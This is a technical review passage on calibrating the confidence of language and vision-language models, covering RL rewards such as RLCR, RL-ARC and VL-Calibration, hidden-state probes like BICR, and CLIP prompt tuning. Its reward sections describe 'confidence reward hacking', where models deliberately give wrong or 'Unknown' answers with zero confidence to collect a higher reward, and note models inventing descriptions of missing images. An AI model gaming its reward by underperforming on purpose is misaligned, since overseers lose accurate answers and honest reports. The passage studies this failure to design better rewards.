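In classification tasks, better calibration can come at the expense of accuracy. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 examples per task. The tasks were commonsense questions and deciding whether a prompt is safe. Confidence was the probability of the final answer token. Averaged over the three models, the results on new examples from the training datasets were:

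| | Accuracy, CommonsenseQA | ECE, CommonsenseQA | Accuracy, OpenAI Moderation | ECE, OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 75.0% | 0.226 | 79.4% | 0.193 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.3% | 0.074 | 86.5% | 0.042 |
| GRPO | 79.8% | 0.187 | 88.5% | 0.113 |
| GRPO with a calibration loss | 78.4% | 0.131 | 88.9% | 0.076 |

GRPO was more accurate than supervised fine-tuning, but its ECE was more than twice as high. The GRPO models reasoned before answering, while the supervised models learned to answer immediately, so this trade-off between accuracy and calibration partly reflects whether the models reasoned. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since supervised fine-tuning had both higher accuracy and lower ECE in the experiment by Xie and colleagues.

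After a model has reasoned, the probability of its final answer token is a poor measure of confidence, as it was on the word problems Ma and colleagues tested. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question from the original models, and in about 95% or more of them the answer token had a probability above 0.99. They then replaced the model's reasoning with text from another question that supported a different answer. The model switched to that answer in at least 92% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The answer token evidently just repeats the conclusion of the reasoning. GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model produces, and in almost none of these did the answer token have a moderate probability.

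Their remedy excludes the answer token from GRPO and trains it with a separate loss. If the answer is correct, the target is a probability of 1 for that answer. If it is wrong, the target is an equal probability for each of the $K$ options. This reduces overconfidence but cannot remove it completely. An answer that is right with probability $p$ has an average target of

$$p + \frac{1-p}{K}$$

With two options and $p = 0.6$, that is 0.8. At the moderation task's 88.9% accuracy, the built-in overconfidence averages 0.056, which could account for most of the measured ECE of 0.076.

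### RLCR: subtracting a Brier penalty

A confidence that the model writes out can vary between samples, so reinforcement learning has different values to choose from. Damani and colleagues use this in reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. With $y = 1$ for a correct answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

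$$R = y - (c-y)^2$$

A correct answer with confidence 0.6 gets a reward of $1 - 0.16 = 0.84$, and a wrong one gets $-0.36$. With confidence 1, the rewards are 1 and $-1$.

Subtracting the expected Brier penalty, $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, from the expected correctness $p$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - (c-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The best confidence is therefore $c = p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model states a confidence of 0.6, and 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20 if it states 1.

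Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also earns the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The Brier penalty alone would not have this effect, because a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. With RLCR, that strategy earns 0, which is less than the expected reward for an answer with any chance of being right and an honestly stated confidence.

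Not every proper scoring rule works in place of the Brier score. With a logarithmic penalty, the expected reward at the best confidence is

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.5$, this is 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.19, so the model would do better to give a surely wrong answer with confidence 0. The same can happen if the Brier penalty has too much weight. These are the expected rewards when the model states its true chance of being right:

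| Chance of being right | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty alone | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Correctness minus log penalty | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

Wherever the value is negative, a deliberate error with confidence 0 earns a higher reward. Damani and colleagues prove that a correctness bonus of $\lambda$ prevents this if, at any given confidence, the penalty for a right answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by at most $\lambda$. A bonus of 1 is enough for the Brier score, since the difference is at most 1. No fixed bonus is enough for the logarithmic score, because the difference grows without limit as confidence approaches 0.

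In a simple guessing task with five possible outcomes, the model saw at most five earlier draws and had to predict the next. Trained with the logarithmic version, it learned to give an invalid answer with confidence 0 nearly every time, and its accuracy fell to zero. With the Brier penalty, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. The logarithmic version did not cause this failure on HotpotQA, where its accuracy of 59.5% was only slightly below RLCR's.

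### How well RLCR works on its training tasks

Damani and colleagues trained one set of models on HotpotQA, removing one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, and another on 15,000 problems from Big-Math. The mathematics results are averages over three datasets:

| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
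| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Correctness-only reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Its confidence scores were moderately good at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. On HotpotQA, its Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.235 for a constant confidence equal to its accuracy. The separate classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict correctness, ranked the mathematics answers considerably better than RLCR did.

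RLCR's reward mattered more for calibration than the written analysis of doubts. Asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis reduced its HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Leaving the analysis out of RLCR's responses raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the correctness-only model's ECE with or without the analysis.

The benefit also depends on the model. In further HotpotQA experiments, OLMo 2 7B had an ECE of 0.38 with the correctness-only reward and 0.09 with RLCR, while Qwen3 8B had 0.36 and 0.23. Qwen3's AUROC was only 0.58 with RLCR, so its stated confidence still did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

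Another way to protect accuracy is to train the answer first and the confidence afterwards. Damani and colleagues started from the correctness-only model and trained it further with the Brier penalty alone. When the penalty affected the whole response, accuracy fell to zero. When it affected only the analysis and the stated confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but the AUROC was 0.53, so the model had mostly learned to state its average accuracy.

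### Which rewards preserved accuracy?

The danger that a model will answer wrongly on purpose is not limited to simple guessing tasks. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call it confidence reward hacking and found it on ordinary datasets. They trained Qwen2.5 3B with a range of rewards, including those in the table of expected rewards above. Its accuracy, in percent, was:

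| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 21.0 |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | 31.2 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 20.3 |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 9.6 |
| Correctness minus log penalty | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 2.0 |
| Correctness minus 0.19 × log penalty | 31.4 | 42.6 | 62.7 | 20.9 |
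| Brier–log hybrid | 31.7 | 29.2 | 61.1 | 19.2 |

HotpotQA-Modified leaves out two sources at random, so some questions are hard to answer from the text. With the doubled Brier penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This fits the theory, which predicts that giving up earns a higher reward than answering only when the chance of success is below 50%. With the full logarithmic penalty, the threshold is about 65%, and accuracy fell more. Some models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

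Selective hacking can be hard to notice because a model may improve on easy questions while giving up on hard ones. Tan and colleagues point out that overall accuracy can even rise during training. But a faulty reward doesn't always cause visible harm. With the doubled Brier penalty, accuracy on hard BigMath problems stayed near 32%, although giving up would have earned a higher reward on many of them. On the unmodified HotpotQA, even the full logarithmic penalty lowered accuracy by only one point. It isn't yet clear when a faulty reward will lead a model to give up on hard questions.

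A logarithmic penalty gives the model no incentive to give up if the penalty's weight is small enough and the model cannot state a confidence too close to 0. Tan and colleagues used a weight of 0.19 and a minimum confidence of about 0.005, which removes the incentive at every confidence the model is allowed to state. Accuracy on all four datasets in the table stayed within a point of the accuracy reached with the correctness-only reward.

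They also proved that a family of rewards encourages both honest confidence and the best possible answer. These rewards differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence compared with underconfidence. With RLCR, overstating and understating confidence by the same amount lowers the expected reward equally. The hybrid reward, which is $c$ for a correct answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, penalizes overconfidence more. If the true chance of being correct is 0.5, stating 0.7 lowers the expected reward by 0.055, while stating 0.3 lowers it by 0.032.

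In experiments with Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B, rewards that penalized overconfidence more heavily generally produced less overconfident models. The exception was Qwen3 4B on DeepMath, where many responses had an invalid format.

Results with the hybrid reward also show that the proof doesn't guarantee good training. This reward gives no incentive to answer wrongly, yet accuracy on hard DeepMath problems was almost 13 points lower than with the correctness-only reward, possibly because the hybrid rewards progress on hard questions so little. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% increases the expected reward by 0.1 with the correctness-only reward, by 0.03 with RLCR and by less than 0.02 with the hybrid. The same effect could explain RLCR's smaller accuracy drop of two points.

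### RL-ARC: adding confidence in the reasoning

A model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, and RLCR rewards high confidence in that case too. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, therefore have the model state two values, a confidence $c_a$ in the answer and a confidence $c_r$ in the reasoning. They subtract another penalty from RLCR's reward:

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} 0.4\,(c_a - c_r)^2 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0.15\,c_r^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

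The penalty keeps the two values close together when the answer is correct and discourages high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. Nobody grades the reasoning itself during training.

Lee and Lee trained three models on Big-Math and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. The averages were:

| Model | Reward | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Correctness only | 56.9% | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
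| | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 8B | Correctness only | 66.6% | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Llama 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Correctness only | 59.5% | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| | RLCR | 52.1% | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| | RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

RLCR lowered the Llama model's accuracy by more than seven points, so the small losses in the original experiments don't generalize to every model. RL-ARC lost less accuracy than RLCR in all three cases and had better calibration. Its advantage over RLCR is uncertain for Qwen2.5 7B, because accuracy varied from 54.1% to 57.6% across the six pairs of penalty weights that Lee and Lee tried. Three of the six benchmarks also have only 30 or 40 problems each, too few for a reliable ECE.

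With the added penalty, the reward is no longer strictly proper for the answer's confidence. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states a confidence of about 0.57 in the answer and 0.46 in the reasoning. This slightly lowers the model's stated confidence, which helps on benchmarks where it is overconfident but can hurt where RLCR is already well calibrated. For Qwen2.5 7B on Big-Math itself, RL-ARC had an ECE of 0.06, compared with 0.03 for RLCR.

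Lee and Lee also tested whether RL-ARC's confidence fits individual answers or is merely lower overall. They shuffled the confidence values among the answers, which raised the average ECE on the mathematics benchmarks from 0.18 to 0.19 and the Brier score from 0.23 to 0.25. They take this as evidence that the values carry information about each answer. But the shuffled values still scored far better than the correctness-only model, which had an ECE of 0.40 and a Brier score of 0.41. Most of the improvement over that model therefore came from lowering confidence overall rather than from learning which answers were wrong.

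## What changes when the model must also read an image?

A vision-language model can misread an image, reason badly about an image it has read correctly, or ignore the image and answer from the wording of the question. For example, a model asked for the color of a banana in a photograph can say "yellow" without using the photograph, and it will usually be right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues, who also developed CCPS, call this failure visual ungroundedness in *Grounded or Guessing?*. Visual ungroundedness is a particular problem for confidence estimation because a familiar question can make the model confident whatever the image contains, even if the banana is green.

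### Answers that don't depend on the image

*MIRAGE* (2026) found that when the image was missing, models described one anyway, often with details that supported the answer they chose. These descriptions looked no different from those of real images. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised accuracy, which suggests that the models had learned patterns in the datasets. At least one frontier model answered three quarters of the questions correctly without images, according to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026). High accuracy on a visual benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the images.

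A single response can't show whether the image mattered. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's responses to the same question with and without the image. Khanmohammadi and colleagues instead replaced the image with a random photograph and checked whether the first token of the answer changed. It stayed the same for 30% of the test questions with Gemma 3 27B and 63% with DeepSeek-VL2. These shares probably overstate how often the models ignore images, because the correct answer can be the same for both images, as when the question is whether there is a dog and neither image shows one.

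### BICR: a probe trained with blacked-out images

Blind-image contrastive ranking, or BICR, trains a probe to give lower confidence when the image disappears. For each training question, the frozen vision-language model processes the prompt once with the real image and once with a black image of the same size. The probe reads the final-layer hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything, and computes a confidence $c_i$ for the real image and $c_i^{\text{blank}}$ for the black one. Its loss has three parts:

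$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{log}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Brier}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}$$

The first part is the logarithmic score for the real image, weighted so that correct and incorrect answers have equal influence overall. The second is the Brier score for the real image. The third compares the two images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \frac{\sum_i y_i \max\bigl(0,\; \gamma - (c_i - c_i^{\text{blank}})\bigr)}{\sum_i y_i}$$

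With a margin $\gamma$ of 0.2, a correct answer with a confidence of 0.8 for the real image and 0.7 for the black image adds a penalty of 0.1. The penalty disappears if the confidence for the black image is 0.6 or lower. It applies only to correct answers, because there is no reason to want the image to raise confidence in a wrong answer.

A probe that gave the same confidence with and without the image would incur a loss equal to the full margin on every correct answer. To avoid this, it has to use features of the hidden state that change when the image is removed. Because the same probe weights process both hidden states, the trained probe needs only the one computed with the real image, so a new question takes a single pass through the model.

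The weighting in the first part also makes the logarithmic score improper. If 70% of the training answers are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of 3/7. An answer with a 70% chance of being right then has its lowest expected penalty at a confidence of 0.5. The Brier term pulls the confidence back up, but some underconfidence seems to remain. In the tests below, answers with a confidence between 0.2 and 0.4 were right 42% of the time.

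Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained probes for five open-weight models with 20,000 questions from GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs. They tested them on about 30,500 questions from seven datasets: new GQA questions, and six other sets that include medical images, financial charts and college-level problems. GPT-5 mini graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 98% of a sample. The averages over the five models, in percent, were:

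| Estimator | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 55.7 | 38.0 | 39.8 |
| Prompt ensemble | 60.0 | 18.5 | 26.1 |
| Self-probing | 65.6 | 27.5 | 29.8 |
| SAPLMA | 72.9 | 12.2 | 21.3 |
| Plain probe, P(IK) | 76.6 | 9.3 | 19.4 |
| BICR | 78.6 | 7.1 | 18.4 |

Self-probing asks the model in a second prompt how likely its answer is to be right. The plain probe reads the same hidden state as BICR and had the same search budget, but it is trained with only the first part of BICR's loss. Its AUROC is 11 points higher than self-probing's, and the other two parts of the loss add only 2 points, so most of the improvement over prompting comes from the hidden states and the graded examples.

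*You Only Think Once* (2026) also found that hidden states help predict whether an answer is correct. It sampled eight answers to each visual mathematics problem and voted among them. Weighting the votes by confidence measures based on token probabilities raised accuracy by at most 0.6 points over a simple majority. A linear probe on middle-layer hidden states predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.72, 0.82 and 0.86 for models of 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. Weighting votes by the probe's scores and cutting off responses that had begun to loop raised accuracy by about one point.

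It's less clear that BICR's lead over the plain probe comes from detecting ungrounded answers. If it did, the lead should be larger on questions where a random photograph left the first token unchanged. On those questions, BICR had a better Brier score than the plain probe for four of the five models. Its average lead was 1.1 points, about the same as its 1.0-point lead on all questions. Its AUROC lead was 1.6 points, compared with 2.1 overall. The comparison is rough because the subset figures were calculated after averaging the scores of five probes. A general improvement in training would explain these results at least as well as an ability to detect ignored images.

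BICR's advantage also depends on how the datasets are weighted. GQA and POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present, make up 71% of the test questions. When each dataset has equal weight, BICR still has significantly better ECE and Brier scores than the plain probe, but its lead in AUROC is no longer statistically significant.

Other methods use a degraded image while the model generates its answer. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) compares the token probabilities for the original image with those for a noisy one at every step, and uses the difference to adjust the answer. On POPE, it changed 34% of LLaVA 1.5 7B's wrong answers, but it also made 761 correct answers wrong, almost 10% of all the correct ones. With a threshold that flags 10% of correct answers, BICR flagged 37% of the wrong ones. The two methods are about equally good at finding errors, but BICR leaves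 the answers unchanged, so a correct answer flagged by mistake only needs to be checked.

BICR requires access to hidden states, so it works only with models whose weights are available. The tests provide little evidence about long responses, since the models could write at most 64 tokens and only 60 test questions were open-ended. Like P(IK), BICR can't distinguish between two answers to the same question.

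### VL-Calibration: separate confidence in seeing and reasoning

Retraining can make a model report where its uncertainty comes from. In the method of Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, the model describes the image, reasons about it and answers, then states one confidence in the description and another in the reasoning. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\Phi = \frac{2\,c_{\text{vis}}\,c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}} + c_{\text{reas}}}$$

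Low visual confidence keeps the overall confidence low, because correct reasoning can't make up for a misread diagram. If the visual confidence is 0.2 and the reasoning confidence is 1, the overall confidence is 0.33, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary average.

Training uses GRPO on 12,000 visual reasoning problems. With the published weights, the reward for a response is

$$R = y - 2(\Phi - y)^2 - 0.4\,(c_{\text{vis}} - s)^2$$

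The difficulty is finding a target $s$ for the visual confidence, because nobody has labelled the descriptions as right or wrong. Xiao and colleagues estimate it from two quantities. The first, $D$, measures how much the token probabilities of the description change when a random 80% of the image is hidden. The second, $H$, is the average entropy of those token probabilities. The raw score is

$$S = \ln D - \ln H$$

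The score is high when the description depends on the image and the model's confidence in its wording is high. The method standardizes the scores within each training batch and maps them to values between 0 and 1 to get $s$. On 1,500 descriptions graded by Gemini 3 Pro, the estimate separated correct from incorrect descriptions with an AUROC of 0.746.

Because of the standardization, a description with an average score always gets a target of 0.5, even if every description in the batch is correct. The visual confidence is therefore trained partly as a relative score rather than as the probability that the description is right. This also conflicts somewhat with the overall confidence, which can reach 0.9 only if the visual confidence is at least 0.82. The small weight of 0.4 presumably limits this conflict.

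The other weight is more surprising. Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty is the reward that caused some of Tan and colleagues' models to give up on hard questions. The same incentive exists here, because a deliberately wrong answer with a reasoning confidence of 0 earns more than an honest attempt with less than a 50% chance of success. It did no visible harm on average. These are the results for Qwen3-VL 4B, averaged over 13 benchmarks:

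| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| RLCR | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| RLCR with two confidences | 70.1% | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Visual target from entropy only | 68.8% | 0.723 | 0.119 |
| Visual target from image dependence only | 70.9% | 0.721 | 0.124 |
| Visual target from both | 71.5% | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| Full VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |

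The full version also changes the penalty on individual tokens of the description by up to 10%, so that uncertain tokens in a poor response count more.

Higher accuracy alone would account for much of the fall in ECE from 0.421 to 0.098. The untrained model's average confidence was about 0.94, so if it had kept that confidence while its accuracy rose to 72.7%, its ECE would have fallen to about 0.21. The comparison with RLCR, the strongest of the other methods, is more informative. RLCR reached an ECE of 0.167, and VL-Calibration is clearly ahead of it in both ECE and AUROC.

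Asking for two confidences did not help by itself. Results improved only once the visual confidence had its own target. Entropy alone, which needs no altered image, lowered ECE as much as entropy combined with a measure of dependence on the image. Adding that measure mainly helped accuracy and ranking. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences between rows may be noise.

Better evidence that the method responds to images comes from removing them. On DynaMath, whose problems come from programs that vary the numbers and graphs, Xiao and colleagues compared the average confidence with and without the image:

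| Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 0.926 | 0.698 |
| RLCR | 0.937 | 0.532 |
| VL-Calibration | 0.834 | 0.218 |

A missing image is an easy case, though. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* trained adapters that make a model decline when the image doesn't support an answer, and tested them on blank images and on wrong images of the right kind, such as a scan of a different patient. Across ten base models, the adapters reduced the rate of unsupported answers from 45–88% to 3–18%. The models stopped answering when the image was blank, and the remaining failures involved wrong images of the right kind. The models also sometimes declined when the image was valid.

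### Does the confidence follow the model's reasoning?

A model can be well calibrated by recognizing which kinds of question it tends to get right, without checking its work. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested for this by changing a model's trajectory (its image description, reasoning and answer) and checking whether its confidence changed. They tested ConfTuner, RLCR and VL-Calibration, all trained on the same data, starting from the same Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

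In one test, Yang and colleagues measured each model's confidence just before an expression of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me recheck", and again after the sentence that contained it. These expressions appeared in 57% of VL-Calibration 4B's trajectories and 23% of the base model's. Confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 49% of cases for VL-Calibration and 79% for the base model, and it didn't tend to fall in either model. In an example they describe as representative, the base model expressed doubt six times, answered incorrectly and stated a confidence of 9 out of 10.

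Another test replaced one part of the trajectory and compared the resulting confidence distributions. When the image description was replaced, the distribution stayed nearly the same in about 40% of cases for the 4B base model and 82% to 90% for VL-Calibration. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the replacement descriptions were supposed to be accurate and lead to the same answer, and a good estimator should often give equally accurate descriptions the same confidence. Replacing the answer is a fairer test. In that test, the distribution stayed nearly the same in 58% to 72% of cases for the base model and 78% to 89% for VL-Calibration.

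Yang and colleagues define two trajectory-grounding scores. Let $\mu$ be the expected confidence, computed from the probabilities of the values 0 to 10 and divided by 10. TGS-self compares the confidence when the model can read its own trajectory $\tau$ with the confidence when a mask hides it:

$$\text{TGS-self} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu(\tau) - \mu(\tau_{\text{masked}})\bigr]$$

The final answer stays visible in both cases. TGS-pair compares a good and a bad version of one component $x$, which is the description, the reasoning or the answer, and averages over the three:

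$$\text{TGS-pair} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{x}\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu(x_{\text{good}}) - \mu(x_{\text{bad}})\bigr]$$

A larger model wrote the good versions with the correct answer in hand. The bad ones contain a single error, such as a wrong count, a reversed comparison or a different answer option. Over ten benchmarks, the averages were:

| Model | AUROC | ECE | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
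| Qwen3-VL 4B | 0.537 | 0.432 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| VL-Calibration 4B | 0.764 | 0.116 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.561 | 0.402 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| VL-Calibration 8B | 0.768 | 0.081 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

A negative TGS-self doesn't prove that a model ignores its reasoning, though Yang and colleagues interpret a score near zero as blindness to the trajectory and a negative score as something worse. The score averages increases and decreases in confidence, which can cancel out. Suppose reading the reasoning raises the confidence in a right answer from 0.7 to 0.9 and lowers it in a wrong one from 0.7 to 0.3. The confidence now separates the two answers perfectly, yet TGS-self is −0.1. The 4B model's score also isn't significantly different from zero.

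TGS-pair is harder to dismiss, but it also has problems. The bad descriptions and chains of reasoning differ from the good ones in fewer than 2% of their words, and another vision-language model picked out the flawed version only 72% to 76% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The flawed reasoning also ends in the right answer, so confidence in the answer needn't fall much. A wrong answer, however, should lower confidence a lot. For VL-Calibration 8B, the three differences in confidence average 0.065, so if none of them is negative, replacing a right answer with a wrong one lowered confidence by at most 0.2.

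ConfTuner and RLCR showed the same general pattern. Their confidence depended least on the image description, and it rose when the mask went from hiding most of the trajectory to all of it. Training with these two methods made confidence somewhat more sensitive to replaced content, so retraining for calibration doesn't always weaken the connection between confidence and content the way VL-Calibration seems to.

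These results are compatible with the large drop in VL-Calibration's confidence when the image is missing. The model still has access to the question and the image when it states its confidence, so it may estimate the problem's difficulty directly from them and make little use of what it has written. Such a confidence estimate can still be useful, as the AUROC of 0.76 shows, but it is less useful for catching a mistake on a question that the model usually gets right.

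The calibration gain from fine-tuning may also depend on how familiar the problems are. Yang and colleagues tested the models on MM-Vet and GQA, two broader sets of visual questions. VL-Calibration 4B had a higher ECE than its base model on both (0.352 against 0.317, and 0.223 against 0.200). The 8B version still had a lower ECE than its base model, but its AUROC was no better.

### CLIP-type classifiers

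CLIP is an older kind of vision-language model that matches images with short texts and does not generate text. One encoder turns the image into a vector, and another does the same for a prompt such as "a photo of a dog". To classify an image, CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the image vector and the text vector for each class, divides by a temperature of 0.01 and applies the softmax function. With two classes and similarities of 0.30 and 0.28, the logits differ by 2 and the confidence is 0.88. If the second similarity falls to 0.27, the confidence rises to 0.95, so small shifts in the text vectors can greatly affect calibration.

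Prompt tuning causes such shifts. It replaces "a photo of a" with vectors learned from a few labelled images per class, while the encoders stay fixed. Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, tuned prompts on some of the classes in 11 datasets and tested them on those classes and on new ones. The results for CoOp, a standard tuning method, were as follows, in percent:

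| | Accuracy, trained classes | ECE, trained classes | Accuracy, new classes | ECE, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without tuning | 69.5 | 3.58 | 74.3 | 4.43 |
| CoOp | 81.0 | 6.35 | 68.3 | 12.45 |
| CoOp, temperature scaling | 83.1 | 2.96 | 66.9 | 9.45 |
| CoOp, training penalties | 82.6 | 2.93 | 69.3 | 4.79 |

The tuned model tends to be underconfident on the trained classes and overconfident on the new ones. A single temperature can't correct both, because underconfidence requires a temperature below 1 and overconfidence requires one above 1.

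Sharifdeen and colleagues instead add two penalties during tuning. One favors a large and consistent gap between the logits of the correct class and its closest competitor. The other keeps the mean and covariance of the class vectors close to their original values. The penalties did no better than temperature scaling on trained classes but much better on new classes, where CLIP without any tuning was more accurate and slightly better calibrated than either. Temperature scaling cannot change accuracy, so the different accuracies in the table must come from separate tuning runs, which makes the comparison imperfect. With MaPLe, another tuning method, the penalties gave an ECE of 4.23% on new classes, compared with 4.61% for DAC, which adjusts the temperature for new classes after tuning.

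Test-time prompt tuning adapts the prompt to each test image without labels. It creates 64 altered copies of the image, keeps the ones with the most confident predictions and minimizes the entropy of the average of those predictions. Low entropy means high confidence, so the procedure makes the model more confident whether or not it is right. In Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026), *Bridging the Confidence Gap*, it raised average accuracy on 11 datasets from 63.95% to 65.19%, but ECE rose from 4.33% to 11.30%. Four methods that add penalties to the tuning brought ECE down to between 4.31% and 5.23%, but lost half or more of the accuracy gain.

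Liang and colleagues correct the model's confidence after adaptation. For each image, their method chooses the temperature that brings the adapted model's confidence closest to that of the original CLIP on the selected copies. Like DACA, it uses the unadapted model as a reference and needs no labels. ECE fell to 4.28%, and accuracy stayed at 65.19%.

A simple temperature works here because much of the damage to calibration is a change of scale. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined images whose predicted class stayed the same after test-time prompt tuning. These were 83% of the images in ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs. Their average confidence rose by 12.9 percentage points and their ECE by 10.5. The paper's correction applies only to images whose entropy fell, and raises the temperature just enough to restore the original entropy. Both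 corrections give each image its own temperature, so they can change which images rank as most doubtful.

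## Which approach wins when they are tested side by side?

No class of method wins consistently in text-only experiments. Calibration-tuning performed best in 2024, lost heavily to a frozen-weight method in 2025 and roughly tied with self-consistency in September 2026. The choice of questions and models explains some of the disagreement, and much of the rest seems to come from how well researchers trained or corrected the methods they compared with their own.

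### Calibration-tuning comes first in 2024

Kapoor and colleagues tested their adapters on MMLU with and without its answer options. In both settings, they compared them against a probe on the frozen final layer, P(True) and verbalized confidence. They also compared them against the probability of the chosen letter when the options were given, and against sampling when they were not.

The adapter with the judging prompt did better than the probe in both formats. The probe beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice questions but did not do well on open answers. A classifier given only sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text computed by a separate model, did about as well as the probe on open answers, so the frozen final layer apparently gave the probe little information beyond the text itself.

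Sampling gave good calibration but ranked answers very poorly. In this method, the model generated ten answers, and the confidence was the share of their combined probability that belonged to answers equivalent to the original one. Verbalized confidence ranked answers about as well as the weaker tuned estimators, but it was poorly calibrated even after temperature scaling. Using larger models didn't bring prompting up to the level of tuning. On open-ended answers, prompting the best untuned model, from the Llama 3 family, gave a much lower AUROC than tuning Llama 2 7B, the weakest of the tuned models.

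Sampling and verbalized confidence were both handicapped, though. Kapoor and colleagues chose the sampling settings arbitrarily, because searching for good ones would have taken too much compute. When they couldn't read a number from the model's reply, they set the verbalized confidence to 0.5, which gives some right and wrong answers the same score.

Temperature scaling is also a poor correction for this test, because it can't lower a confidence from above 0.5 to below it, and models get most open MMLU questions wrong. Even the newer Llama 3.1 8B answered only 30% of them correctly in later tests by Khanmohammadi and colleagues. At that accuracy, if nearly all the stated confidences are above 0.5, no temperature can bring ECE much below 0.2, but Platt scaling or isotonic regression could.

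### A frozen-weight method reverses the order

The tests by Khanmohammadi and colleagues used the same training datasets as Kapoor and colleagues, but newer and mostly larger models. Their own method, CCPS, keeps the weights fixed and measures how easily a push to the final hidden state changes the answer. It had a lower ECE than calibration-tuning for every model on MMLU:

| Model | Format | ECE, tuned | ECE, CCPS | AUROC, tuned | AUROC, CCPS |
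|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple choice | 0.107 | 0.065 | 0.628 | 0.771 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Multiple choice | 0.121 | 0.063 | 0.648 | 0.816 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Multiple choice | 0.082 | 0.058 | 0.565 | 0.833 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Multiple choice | 0.452 | 0.063 | 0.516 | 0.828 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | 0.088 | 0.080 | 0.709 | 0.693 |
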